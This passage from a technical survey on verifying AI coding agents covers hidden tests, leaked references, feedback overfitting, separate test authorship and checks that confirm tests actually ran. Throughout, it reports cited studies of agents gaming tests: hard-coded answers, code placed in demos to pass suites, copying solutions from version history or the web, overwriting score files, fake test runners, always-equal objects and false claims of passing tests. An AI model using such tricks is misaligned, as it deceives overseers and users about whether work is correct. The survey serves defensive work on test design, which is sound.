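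- Eight accepted solutions by contestants had to agree on the expected output.
- A validator written from the problem statement had to confirm that the input was legal.
- Slow brute-force programs settled disputed answers.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed 589 wrong submissions that the official tests had missed. Five agents together exposed 906.

The checks removed many false alarms. The researchers dropped 125 of Codex's 729 reproducible failures because a larger group of accepted programs agreed with the submission rather than with the original eight. Nearly all of the 125 came from a single problem, which shows that even eight independent programs can share a mistake. Across the five agents, the researchers also dropped 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. They avoided the duplicate-element difficulty by excluding problems with more than one right answer.

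AtCoder's official tests were still very good. When rerun on submissions that the site had rejected, they caught 93.6% of logic bugs, while the agents' inputs caught 91.9% to 93.2%. The same number of random inputs did about 11 percentage points worse than the official tests. The official tests and the agents' inputs each caught faults that the other missed, so passing a strong hidden suite is good evidence of correctness, but a second check may still find faults.

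### What hidden tests catch

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. The measure is

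*Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out tests, especially on big tasks. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs. Most failures were less blatant. For example, some features worked separately but didn't share data.

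Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, but a program written without cheating can have a gap too. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat, makes the same objection and counts a solution as cheating only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

The *EVILGENIE* results support that distinction. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. Fourteen solutions passed every visible case but failed at least one hidden case. On inspection, seven were cheating and three were heuristics, shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts; three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

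Hidden cases also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed everything because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. Another heuristic solved inputs up to size 3 by brute force and printed 0 for everything larger, because the answer was usually 0. More hidden cases of the same kind would rarely catch this, since most of them would also have the answer 0. The remedy is to give the hidden inputs their own coverage quotas.

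A language model that read the finished code was better at detecting cheating. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Contest programs are short, though, and the researchers confirmed only 12 cases of cheating in total. A team that only wants working software can reject a failing program without knowing whether the agent cheated.

### Passing hidden tests without building the library

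Hidden tests check only the code they run. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), agents had to rebuild a table component from one web framework as a reusable library for another. The original component served as both specification and reference. A suite of 222 browser tests compared the new version with the original through a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents could not read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could execute them and see by name which ones passed.

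Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never executed the suite and passed 161. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one of the four main parts of the component worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent reported a finished component but delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

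Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library code with code that does nothing. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In another, where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. An agent could do the same with `find` by leaving a broken version in the library and putting a working copy in the script that the hidden tests call. A team can catch this by running the hidden tests on a do-nothing mutant of the delivered library, where they should fail.

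The agents had explicit instructions to build reusable parts. In half of the runs with test access, the prompt also described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 routed everything through its library in all three runs with that warning, while GPT-5.5 ignored the warning in both runs where it used the tests. The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

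### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM, a security software company, relies on hidden tests more heavily than most. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes a team whose rules forbid people to write or review the code. McCarthy says the team's agents soon took shortcuts such as `return true` to pass narrow tests. An agent could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

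StrongDM's AI team writes "scenarios", descriptions of how a user would work through a task from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, and a language model judges the results. The team estimates "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of recording a pass or fail. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026) compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

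The scenarios run against agent-built copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Okta. Willison quotes a comment by the copies' creator saying that the team checked them for compatibility with each service's popular public client libraries. This is a sensible precaution, because the copies then have to work with code the agents didn't write. But McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults the scenarios caught or missed, so the account shows how a company can organize hidden tests but not how well they work.

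### How hidden material leaks

Hiding a reference takes more than leaving it out of the agent's folder. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training improved its score on a benchmark of real bug fixes by 20% over a weekend. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to the projects' version history, which still contained the later fixes. After the team removed those fixes, agents looked for the solutions on public code-hosting sites, in package archives and elsewhere on the web.

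Blocking the main code-hosting site helped, but the test set-up needed the site to install other software, and developers have good reasons to read the code of libraries they use. An explicit instruction not to copy solutions reduced copying but did not end it.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that agents searched the version history in 21% of attempts during training runs for Alibaba's Qwen models. The team had already removed later changes from the history, and attempts that searched it succeeded slightly less often than average (57% against 60%). Only 4% of attempts retrieved a solution from elsewhere, but 72% of those succeeded. These figures are only correlations, but they suggest that cleaning the history works and that agents can still find solutions elsewhere.

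The harm from a leak depends on what the agent sees. An agent that copies the linear scan delivers a slow but correct `find`. But if the reference has a bug, the copy has it too, and the comparison cannot reveal it. A leaked list of hidden cases is worse, because the agent can store the answers without writing a search.

Agents can also guess hidden cases that nobody leaks. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models repeatedly improve programs for graphics processors. The models saw scores for a few configurations, and one more stayed hidden until the end. In 16 of the 53 runs that improved the visible score, the improvement did not carry over to the hidden configuration. One program ran 36.5 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but gave wrong results on the hidden one.

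For three tasks, the instructions had accidentally named the hidden configuration. Four winning programs contained a special branch for it, so they passed a check that was meant to measure generality. When Gallego removed the name and repeated the runs, those branches disappeared. But if a setting has only two or three standard values, an agent can write a branch for each even when the instructions don't name the hidden one. Hidden inputs are safer when they come from a range too large to list, such as random lists of many lengths.

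### How feedback wears out a hidden set

Even a perfectly hidden test set becomes less useful each time the agent learns how it did. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out a limit on the damage. Suppose that any wrong program chosen in advance has a probability of at most β of passing the hidden set. If the agent then receives k yes-or-no answers about that set, those answers can come out in at most 2^k ways. They can therefore lead the agent to at most 2^k different programs, and adding up the risks gives

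*probability that a wrong program passes ≤ 2^k · β*

If 400 hidden inputs are drawn at random, and a program counts as wrong when it fails on at least 5% of such inputs, then β is 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million. The limit rises to about one in 800 after 20 answers and exceeds 1 after 30, at which point it no longer guarantees anything.

This is the worst case, and the risk depends heavily on the kind of feedback. Suppose the agent learns only whether its program passed the whole set, and the process stops at the first pass. Before each attempt, the only possible history is a string of failures, so 30 attempts multiply the risk by at most 30. Named results for each test reveal far more. In *Building to the Test*, each run of the suite returned 222 named results, and one agent ran it 114 times.

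Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with data that contain no pattern. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst builds a classifier from 500 attributes that seem to predict the label in both sets. The classifier scores over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy is 50%.

The proposed remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. One version, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits both the number of questions, m, and the number of answers that report a problem, B. This multiplies the risk by at most m^B. With 100 questions and two reported problems, the factor is at most 10,000, compared with 2^100 for unrestricted answers. Another version, Thresholdout, prevented the false 63%. It confirms a training result if the held-out result is close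 to it, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard for machine-learning contests that updates a team's score only when a submission improves on the team's best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version on agents that train models, telling the agent only whether each new model was an improvement. This worked at least as well as showing the full score, and the chosen models also did well on fresh data. Agents overfitted heavily when they could read the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

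So a few bits of feedback may do less harm in practice than in the worst case. But those models were scored on thousands of examples, which are hard to satisfy one by one. A hidden suite for a program may have only a few dozen cases, and Gallego's results show that models readily write separate branches for a few known cases.

A team with a reference implementation can largely avoid the problem by drawing new inputs for every comparison. The agent then can't use old answers to predict the next inputs, although it may still learn what kinds of input the generator tends to produce. A team with a fixed suite should use it late and rarely, report only an overall result, and replace any test whose details it reveals. If the team shows the agent a failing input to help with the repair, that input becomes a visible test.

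Fresh inputs don't help if they are too few or of the wrong kind. If each independent input exposes a fault with probability p, then N inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, whether or not the agent has seen them, so a small hidden set can miss a rare fault. And a `find` that always returns −1 would usually pass a hidden comparison on lists that rarely contain the target x.

### Software without a reference

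New software usually has no existing reference to compare it with, but a slow, simple version is sometimes easy to write, as with the linear scan. An older release can serve as the reference for behaviour that should stay the same. Part of a program may also have a reference when the whole does not. For example, tests for a new booking system could compare its date arithmetic with that of an established library.

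The AtCoder audit had hundreds of accepted programs for each problem, and Xie and colleagues note that they have not extended their method to tasks that come only with a specification. For those tasks, the team can commission a reference from a person or another agent. The reference helps only if its author makes different mistakes from the program's author. In Luu's experiment, agents that wrote both versions themselves seldom made different mistakes in the two.

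## Separating the author of the properties from the author of the code

Suppose again that the specification requires `find` to return the first index that holds x. An agent misses the word "first", writes an ordinary binary search and tests only that the returned index holds x. On [7, 7, 7], the search for 7 returns 1. The specification requires 0, but the test passes because index 1 also holds 7.

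The test can still look excellent. It discards nothing, draws plenty of lists with duplicates and kills every mutant that breaks the rule the agent had in mind. All it lacks is two lines:

```python
    if i > 0:
        assert xs[i - 1] != x
```

An author who overlooked "first" has no reason to write them.

If a separate tester writes the properties and only the coder misses a word in the specification, the test fails and someone rereads it. If both miss the word, the test passes and the error stays in the code.

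*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of agreement a "cycle of self-deception". In one example, a function should return the prime factors of 12 as [2, 2, 3]. A model that misses repeated factors may write both code that returns [2, 3] and a test that expects it. A property can sometimes break the cycle even when the same model writes it. Here, a property requiring the product of the factors to equal the input would catch the error, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 12.

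### How often a shared misreading escapes

Let q be the probability that the coder misreads a requirement. Let r be the probability that the tester then makes the same mistake. The error escapes with probability

*q · r*

Suppose q is 5%. If the tester is equally error-prone and the two authors' mistakes are unrelated, r is also 5%, and 0.25% of requirements end up wrong and undetected. If r is 60%, that share is 3%, twelve times as many. A single author who never reconsiders has an r of 100%, so the full 5% go undetected.

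A high r is hard to notice from the test results. The tests reveal that the code gets q(1 − r) of the requirements wrong, which is 4.75% when the mistakes are unrelated and 2% when r is 60%. The team with the less independent tester sees fewer failures and might conclude that its code is better.

The formula assumes that a tester who reads the requirement correctly will write a test that catches the error. If that test misses the error with probability m, the escape rate becomes

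*q · (r + (1 − r) · m)*

Claude Opus 5's suites missed about 45% of the mutants in TestSuiteBench. With m = 45% and r = 60%, 3.9% of requirements escape. Making the mistakes unrelated reduces this to 2.4%, making the tests perfect reduces it to 3%, and doing both reduces it to 0.25%. Separate authorship therefore adds to the checks on test strength but can't replace them.

### Mistakes that independent authors share

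The classic evidence on r comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. The system should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

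Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest this happened because they found surprisingly similar parts of the problem hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

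*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents and the original specification. The study tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous.

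Diversity still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average majority vote among three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

These averages also bound r. A group of three fails when at least two of its programs fail, so two programs picked at random fail together on average on between 44 inputs (if exactly two of the three fail each time) and 131 (if all three do). Dividing by 387 gives an r between 11% and 34%. If the programs failed independently, r would be about 0.04%.

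These numbers are for pairs of programs, and a program paired with a property may behave differently. Two programs can also fail on the same input with different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect. But everyday specifications are probably more ambiguous than Knight and Leveson's, which they had rewritten to remove the ambiguities that came up in an earlier experiment.

Models can also agree closely on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one collection of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. That pair is an extreme case, but more accurate models generally agreed more on their errors. To get r, this agreement rate has to be multiplied by the chance that the tester is wrong when the coder is.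 An r of 60% therefore seems pessimistic for a carefully written specification, but plausible for a vague requirement that both authors have to guess at.

### Five degrees of separation

A team can separate the two authors to different degrees. Each row in this table adds to the separation in the rows above it.

| Separation | What it removes | What can still put the same error in both |
|---|---|---|
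| New prompt, same conversation | The instruction to finish the code, which favours tests that pass | The coder's reasoning, which is still in view |
| New context | The coder's reasoning and conclusions | The code, if the tester can read it |
| No access to the code | Expected results copied from what the code does | The model's own reading habits |
| Different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Training data and habits that models share |
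| Properties written by a person | Mistakes that only language models make | Mistakes that people make too, and flaws in the specification |

This order is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and recommend asking what evidence one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. If the oracle was derived from the code, the only evidence is the code itself, including its bugs. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Mughal and Bilal also rank references by independence, starting with a separately developed program, then a comparison among existing programs, then agreement among programs that one model wrote. They describe their ordering of sources as conceptual, and note that a well-tested reference can be more trustworthy than a defective specification.

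In Property-Generated Solver (He et al.), a Generator writes and repairs the program, while a Tester writes properties, turns them into code and generates inputs. But the prompt for the property-checking code includes the candidate program, so the Tester can copy the Generator's misreadings of the task.

The system still solved 74.5% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench with a version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 64.4% for the model alone and 72.5% for the best competing method. One likely reason is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. On the hard problems, an older DeepSeek model wrote a correct program 1.1% of the time but an accurate check 48.9% of the time. When the tester succeeds this often where the coder fails, r is well below 100% even if both roles use the same model. But about half of the checks on hard problems were wrong, and some of those would reject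 correct code.

To remove bad checks, the Tester runs each one on the examples in the problem statement and drops any that reject a correct answer. This filter wouldn't catch a property that ignores the word "first" and accepts any matching index. If the specification said that searching [7, 7, 7] for 7 gives 0, that property would accept 0 and pass the filter. The Tester also looks for checks that accept an earlier program's known wrong output, which could expose the problem, but only if someone already knows that returning 1 is wrong.

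Another approach is to look for suspicious agreement among many programs and tests. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one model write many programs and tests, then runs every test on every program. If only a few programs pass a test, the test may share a mistake with them, so the system has the model replace the test that the fewest programs pass. With a small Qwen model, this and other repairs raised the share of problems solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of tests with correct expected answers from 14.6% to 78.3%.

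This works when most of the programs are right about the point being tested. If eight of ten programs share a misreading and return any matching index, while the other two correctly return the first, a test that requires the first has little support, and the system may replace it.

### Whether the tester should see the code

Hiding the code prevents the tester from copying the coder's mistakes, but reading the code helps the tester choose which inputs to test. If the code starts `hi` at `len(xs) - 2`, a tester who reads it can see that the last element should be tested.

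*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-collusion" for a problem that can arise when one model is trained to write both the code and the tests. The model earns reward for code that passes and for tests that find faults. If it can see its own code, it can write trivial tests, and the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. The usual remedy is to hide the code, but this makes the tests generic.

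Code-A1 instead uses two models with opposing goals. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test model gets a higher reward when they fail. The test model can therefore read the code safely, since writing easy tests would not raise its reward. In one example, a program that looks for three numbers adding up to zero passed the human-written tests but mishandled duplicates. The test model learned to try inputs like [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the fault.

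Hiding the code from the test model lowered the smallest code model's score on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, from 72.7% to 68.7%, and its average over three benchmarks from 57.0% to 55.0%. The tests also killed fewer mutants. The 57.0% average was only slightly better than the 55.9% from self-play, in which one model had both jobs but couldn't see the code while writing tests. That comparison doesn't measure self-collusion, because hiding the code during self-play had already prevented it.

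Code-A1 also relies on a trusted solution to every problem to correct the expected answer in each test. The two models start as copies of the same model and may well misread a problem in the same way, but the trusted solution, which new software usually lacks, keeps those misreadings out of the tests.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied the same conflict in bug fixes. A coding agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a separate model read the bug report and the patch and wrote a test. They kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code. They worried that the model would fit its tests to the patch, but on 32 tasks from the web framework Django they found no test that accepted the agent's patch and rejected the official one. Tests written without access to the patch did worse, though Guo and colleagues give no figure for the difference.

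Their search would miss an important kind of fitting, in which the property is too lenient. For example, a tester who reads a binary search that returns any matching index may write a property that allows any matching index. That property accepts both the faulty code and a correct program, so it wouldn't count as fitted. The tests were often too lenient. On a separate set of 121 tasks, when a GPT-5.4 patch failed the new test, it was wrong 82% of the time. When a patch passed, it was correct only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% of all patches in the set that were correct. These rates come from few patches, because the automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases, but they suggest that passing one test is very weak evidence that a patch is correct.

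*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and keeps the solution's code from the tester. The system produces training tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the result. One agent writes scripts that build the starting state and a correctly finished state, and another writes the scoring program. Wang and colleagues explain that if one agent does both, the scoring program tends to check the steps that built the finished state instead of whether the task is done.

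The agent that writes the scoring program therefore runs in its own sandbox. It can see the instruction and the two states, but not the other agent's scripts or working folder. A coordinating agent sends both agents back for another round until the scoring program can distinguish the two states and other conditions are met. Language models then vote on the tasks that pass, and an agent does a trial run of them. The system produced 32,112 tasks this way.

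The barrier hides the scripts but not their results, which can also pass a misreading on to the tester. A tester who can't see `find` but can see that it returned 1 for [7, 7, 7] may conclude that any matching index is fine. The evidence that the barrier works is indirect. Training on the tasks was stable, which would be unlikely if the scores were easy to exploit, but no training run used tasks made without the barrier for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier doesn't rule out scoring programs that are too loose.

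A team can get much of the benefit of both approaches by splitting the test between two agents. One agent writes the properties from the specification, ideally before any code exists, and neither agent can change them afterwards. The other reads the finished code and may add inputs but not remove any. It might notice that the search returns whichever match it finds first, and add lists with many duplicates. The fixed properties then determine whether 1 is an acceptable answer.

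In a Code-A1 experiment close to this arrangement, the test model read the code but chose only the inputs, and the trusted solution supplied the answers. The code model's average fell only from 57.0% to 56.6%, a much smaller drop than hiding the code caused. Seeing the code may therefore help mostly with choosing inputs, which is also the safer job for a test writer who has seen it.

### How separate authors can still produce a bad test

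Two authors can follow every rule of separation and still produce a test that checks little. A tester can avoid false alarms by writing only properties that are obviously true, such as that the result is an integer no smaller than −1. The coder then passes at once, and neither has a reason to complain. In Code-A1, the test model settled on trivial tests when the researchers rewarded it only for valid ones. Mutants derived from the specification, such as a `find` that returns any matching index, would reveal that such properties are too weak.

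Separation can also fail when the tester receives the task. Coding agents often start other agents and write their instructions. If the agent that wrote `find` asks a new agent to "write property tests for a function that returns an index holding x", the tester never sees the word "first". For this error, r is close to 100% even though the new agent has a fresh context and no access to the code, and may be a different model. The software that runs the agents should therefore give both the original specification, with no summary by either.

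Knight and Leveson were careful about independence. Students emailed their questions about the specification, and the answer went to everybody only if a question revealed a general flaw. Knight and Leveson regarded the independence in an earlier experiment as merely syntactic, because one person had written all three of its specifications, each in a different language.

A coder can also get past a failure by arguing that the property is wrong. When the tester's property rejects [7, 7, 7] → 1, the coder may reply that the tester misunderstood the specification and ask for a weaker property. Sometimes the coder will be right, as with the false alarm about the date of Easter. Someone other than the coder should decide, by finding the words in the specification that settle the question. If nothing in the specification settles it, the specification is ambiguous, and correcting it helps both the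 coder and the tester.

The choice of tester model probably matters less than these points. When Holloway and colleagues had models test each other's programs, leniency towards their own code did not explain how often programs failed. But a different model is usually easy to try, and it removes at least the mistakes peculiar to one model.

### How agents pick up cheating from each other

Separate agents usually exchange code, plans or notes, which can spread cheating as well as honest mistakes. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on programming tasks, then let other models work with them.

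The cheating models used three tricks. They ended the test program early with a signal that everything had passed, added a configuration file that changed failures into passes in the report, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. A `find` that returned such an object would pass the comparison `find(xs, x) == scan(xs, x)` on every input. The researchers counted a submission as cheating only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter set-up that blocked the tricks.

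In one experiment, other models saw ten of a cheating model's passing solutions to different tasks before writing their own code. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again with the error messages, it cheated in about 25% of cases.

A cheating model that wrote only the plan caused every model that carried out the plan to cheat on some tasks, from at most 3% of them for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. With an honest planner, there was almost no cheating.

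Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as code passes from agent to agent. Suppose each agent sees k passing solutions from the previous one. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheating solution among them, and u the probability that it solves a task when it sees none. While cheating is rare, its share of the passing solutions changes at each step by a factor of about

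*R = k · θ / u*

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 2 on hard tasks where u is 25%, so the share of cheating doubles at each step. On easy tasks where u is 80%, R is about 0.6, and cheating dies out as honest solutions displace it. In a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating became more common after the original cheater left. The code comments justifying it also became more persuasive.

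These experiments used fixed test cases, but an agent that reads the coder's work while writing properties is exposed to the same influence. It might copy a configuration file that hides failures, or accept a comment explaining why a check is unnecessary. So the agent writing the properties should not have access to plans, comments, shared notes, old solutions or the current code.

Adding a separate reviewing agent that could send code back for another attempt also reduced cheating in the final code. This was true of every reviewer the researchers tried, and several cut cheating to almost nothing. Most reviewers let more cheating through when they could see that the code had passed its tests, so it is better to withhold the test results from them. Even the strictest reviewers rejected some honest solutions, so a team that counts only the cheating they catch will overestimate their usefulness.

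## Checking that the checks ran and can fail

Each safeguard in the earlier sections produces a number that can look perfect because the tool measured nothing. A comparison that never starts finds no disagreement with the reference, and a mutation tool that makes no mutants reports no surviving mutants. Unlike early returns, which can hide discards within a test that otherwise runs, these failures can mean that the whole check didn't run.

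A team can keep the settings, counts and reports where the agent can't write to them. It can also run each check on deliberately bad test suites, which the check must reject before anyone relies on it.

### Passes from checks that never ran

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate, an automatic step that blocks a software release unless its checks pass. One day it passed a release after 48 seconds, although neither of the two checks in one group had run, and only six of the eight in another had. The missing checks needed a database that nobody had set up, so they raised errors and the gate marked them "unavailable". The gate looked for violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and passed the release. The problem lasted about two weeks.

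Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number expected. It also adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release as a failure does. The next build failed on the same six of eight. Six of the 11 tests that Jeon wrote for the new rule failed on the old code, which had treated an empty set of results as a pass.

Checks are often skipped where they matter most. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) studied automatic checks on interactive programs that an AI agent builds for users. The system skipped checks when it judged a program unsafe to probe, and recorded each skip as a pass. It skipped them on 144 of 895 broken programs but on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. So a check that had to probe the running program could catch at most about 84% of the broken ones. The figures come from one system, and the samples may overlap.

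A check can also run without catching what it is meant to catch. In the same system, a detector for blank screens flagged none of 90 programs that people had labelled blank. Testing the detector on a single deliberately blank screen would reveal this fault, which a count of runs would miss.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks with a separate grader for each step, and attacked the graders during development. On early versions, one attack succeeded by using a background process to overwrite the score file with full marks, and another by using a fake copy of the test runner that reported every test as passing.

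The final graders run the agent's code under an account that can't write the score or read the expected answers. They also stop the agent's processes before computing the score. A step gets no credit if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, the build fails, or grading exceeds its time limit, so an agent can't gain by preventing tests from running.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a record. When agents in this benchmark called a step complete and named no shortcoming, the grader failed it 57% of the time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude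 Code in 2, while most configurations never did.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's work counts as finished only when a separate gate accepts it. The agent can't write the gate's code or reference data. After every turn, the system checks for changes to protected files and for new test configuration files, which could alter which tests run. It logs each verdict with a hash of the previous log entry, so that later edits are detectable. Someone still has to keep the latest hash elsewhere, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash.

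A protected record is still unreliable if the value in it comes from the agent's code. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. Their own system required a written reason with every pass and checked that it wasn't empty by calling a method of the reason object, so an empty object could pass if its method was written to report that it wasn't empty. The same problem arises in the `find` test if `find` returns an object written to compare equal to anything. The runner can prevent this by requiring `type(i) is int` before it compares `i` with the reference's answer.

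### A minimal protocol

A team could check an agent's property tests in five steps:

1. Store the settings, such as the number of inputs, the discard limit, the quotas and the choice of mutants, in a file that the agent can't write.
2. Run the tests on the unchanged program, and stop if they fail.
3. Compare the number of test cases that ran with the number declared.
4. Count the assertions that ran.
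5. Run one planted bad suite for each check, and one good suite, and require the expected verdict on each.

The counts lead to a verdict through a very short function:

```python
def verdict(failures, ran, declared, compared, required):
    if failures > 0:
        return "fail"
    if ran < declared or compared < required:
        return "unable to determine"
    return "pass"
```

Failures are checked first because a property test may stop at its first counterexample and so run fewer cases than declared. The code is accepted only if the result is "pass".

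The declared number must come from somewhere the agent can't change. Jeon derives it from the definitions of the checks, so adding a check raises it automatically. But if an agent writes those definitions, deleting a test also lowers the expected number. Deriving the list of expected checks from the specification or the program's public functions is safer. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a test that reads the list of request formats from the program's exports. If a developer adds a format without covering it, the test fails.

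Requiring the declared number of inputs also catches some bad generators. Hypothesis stops early once it has tried every input a small generator can produce, so the generator with three fixed inputs would fall far short of 100, even though it met every boundary quota. A property that really has only a few possible inputs needs a lower declared number.

As before, only the comparison that matters should count. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, had to exclude placeholder tests that contained only `assertTrue(true)`. For `find`, the test should count how often it checks that a returned index holds x. With the simplified generator from the earlier sections, x is in the list in about 42% of runs. Requiring 20 such comparisons in 100 runs is safe, since a correct `find` would fall short in only about one in a million sets of 100 runs.

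The planted suites for `find` could look like this:

| Planted suite | Its defect | What must reject it |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs discarded | `assume(False)` comes before the call to `find` | Discard limit |
| No boundary inputs | Every list has five different values, with x in the middle | Boundary quotas |
| Always true | The oracle is `assert True` | Mutation score |
| Always false | The oracle is `assert False` | Run on a trusted program |

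Each flawed suite is otherwise a copy of a good one, and the check for its flaw must reject it. The mutation check alone would accept the always-false suite, which fails on every mutant. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up programs, similarly tests its checks on eight invalid programs, each of which must fail the check for the requirement it violates.

Separate authorship produces no score, but a team can test the barrier between the authors. The team tries to open the coder's program from inside the tester's sandbox, and the check passes only if the attempt fails. A mistyped path would also make it fail, so the same command must succeed outside the sandbox.

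The planted suites should go through the same runner as the agent's tests, on the same machine and in the same session. Otherwise a check could work on the planted suites and never start on the real ones.

### Good cases and empty plants

The protocol also needs a good suite, because a check that rejects everything would reject all four planted suites. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 agent-written checkers that rejected valid work. For eight of them, no correct example had fully passed in the agent's own trials. The other eight had accepted correct examples, but only of the kinds that the faulty check allowed. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which agents write checkers under an instruction never to write one that is always true or always false. The instruction is sensible, but a team still has to test whether the agent followed it.

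One correct example may also be too few to test a checker. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use engineering software, tested its checkers on 96 reference solutions, 85 alternative solutions and 21 empty submissions. Before the checkers ran, the task authors labelled which of the alternative and defective cases should pass, and a second person reviewed the labels. After some repairs, the checkers accepted all the solutions and rejected all the empty submissions. Labelling the cases first makes it harder to explain away an unexpected verdict.

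An attempt to plant a fault can leave the code unchanged. The checker for *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, rejected all 1,480 planted wrong repairs, but some of those repairs had changed no file. In those cases the checker was grading the original faulty program. Similarly, a script that plants a fault in `find` by replacing `mid + 1` would change nothing if the agent had written `1 + mid`. The runner should confirm that the planted version differs from the original.

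### Deleting a checker's refusals one at a time

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) measures how well tests protected a checker that Hill wrote. The checker examines bundles of files that people submit as evidence for reported results. It has 112 refusal statements, each recording a reason to reject a bundle.

Hill mutation-tested the checker by disabling 112 refusal statements one at a time and rerunning the tests. The tests included 114 unit tests, a valid bundle that the checker had to accept and 16 altered bundles that it had to refuse. For 75 of the statements, every test still passed.

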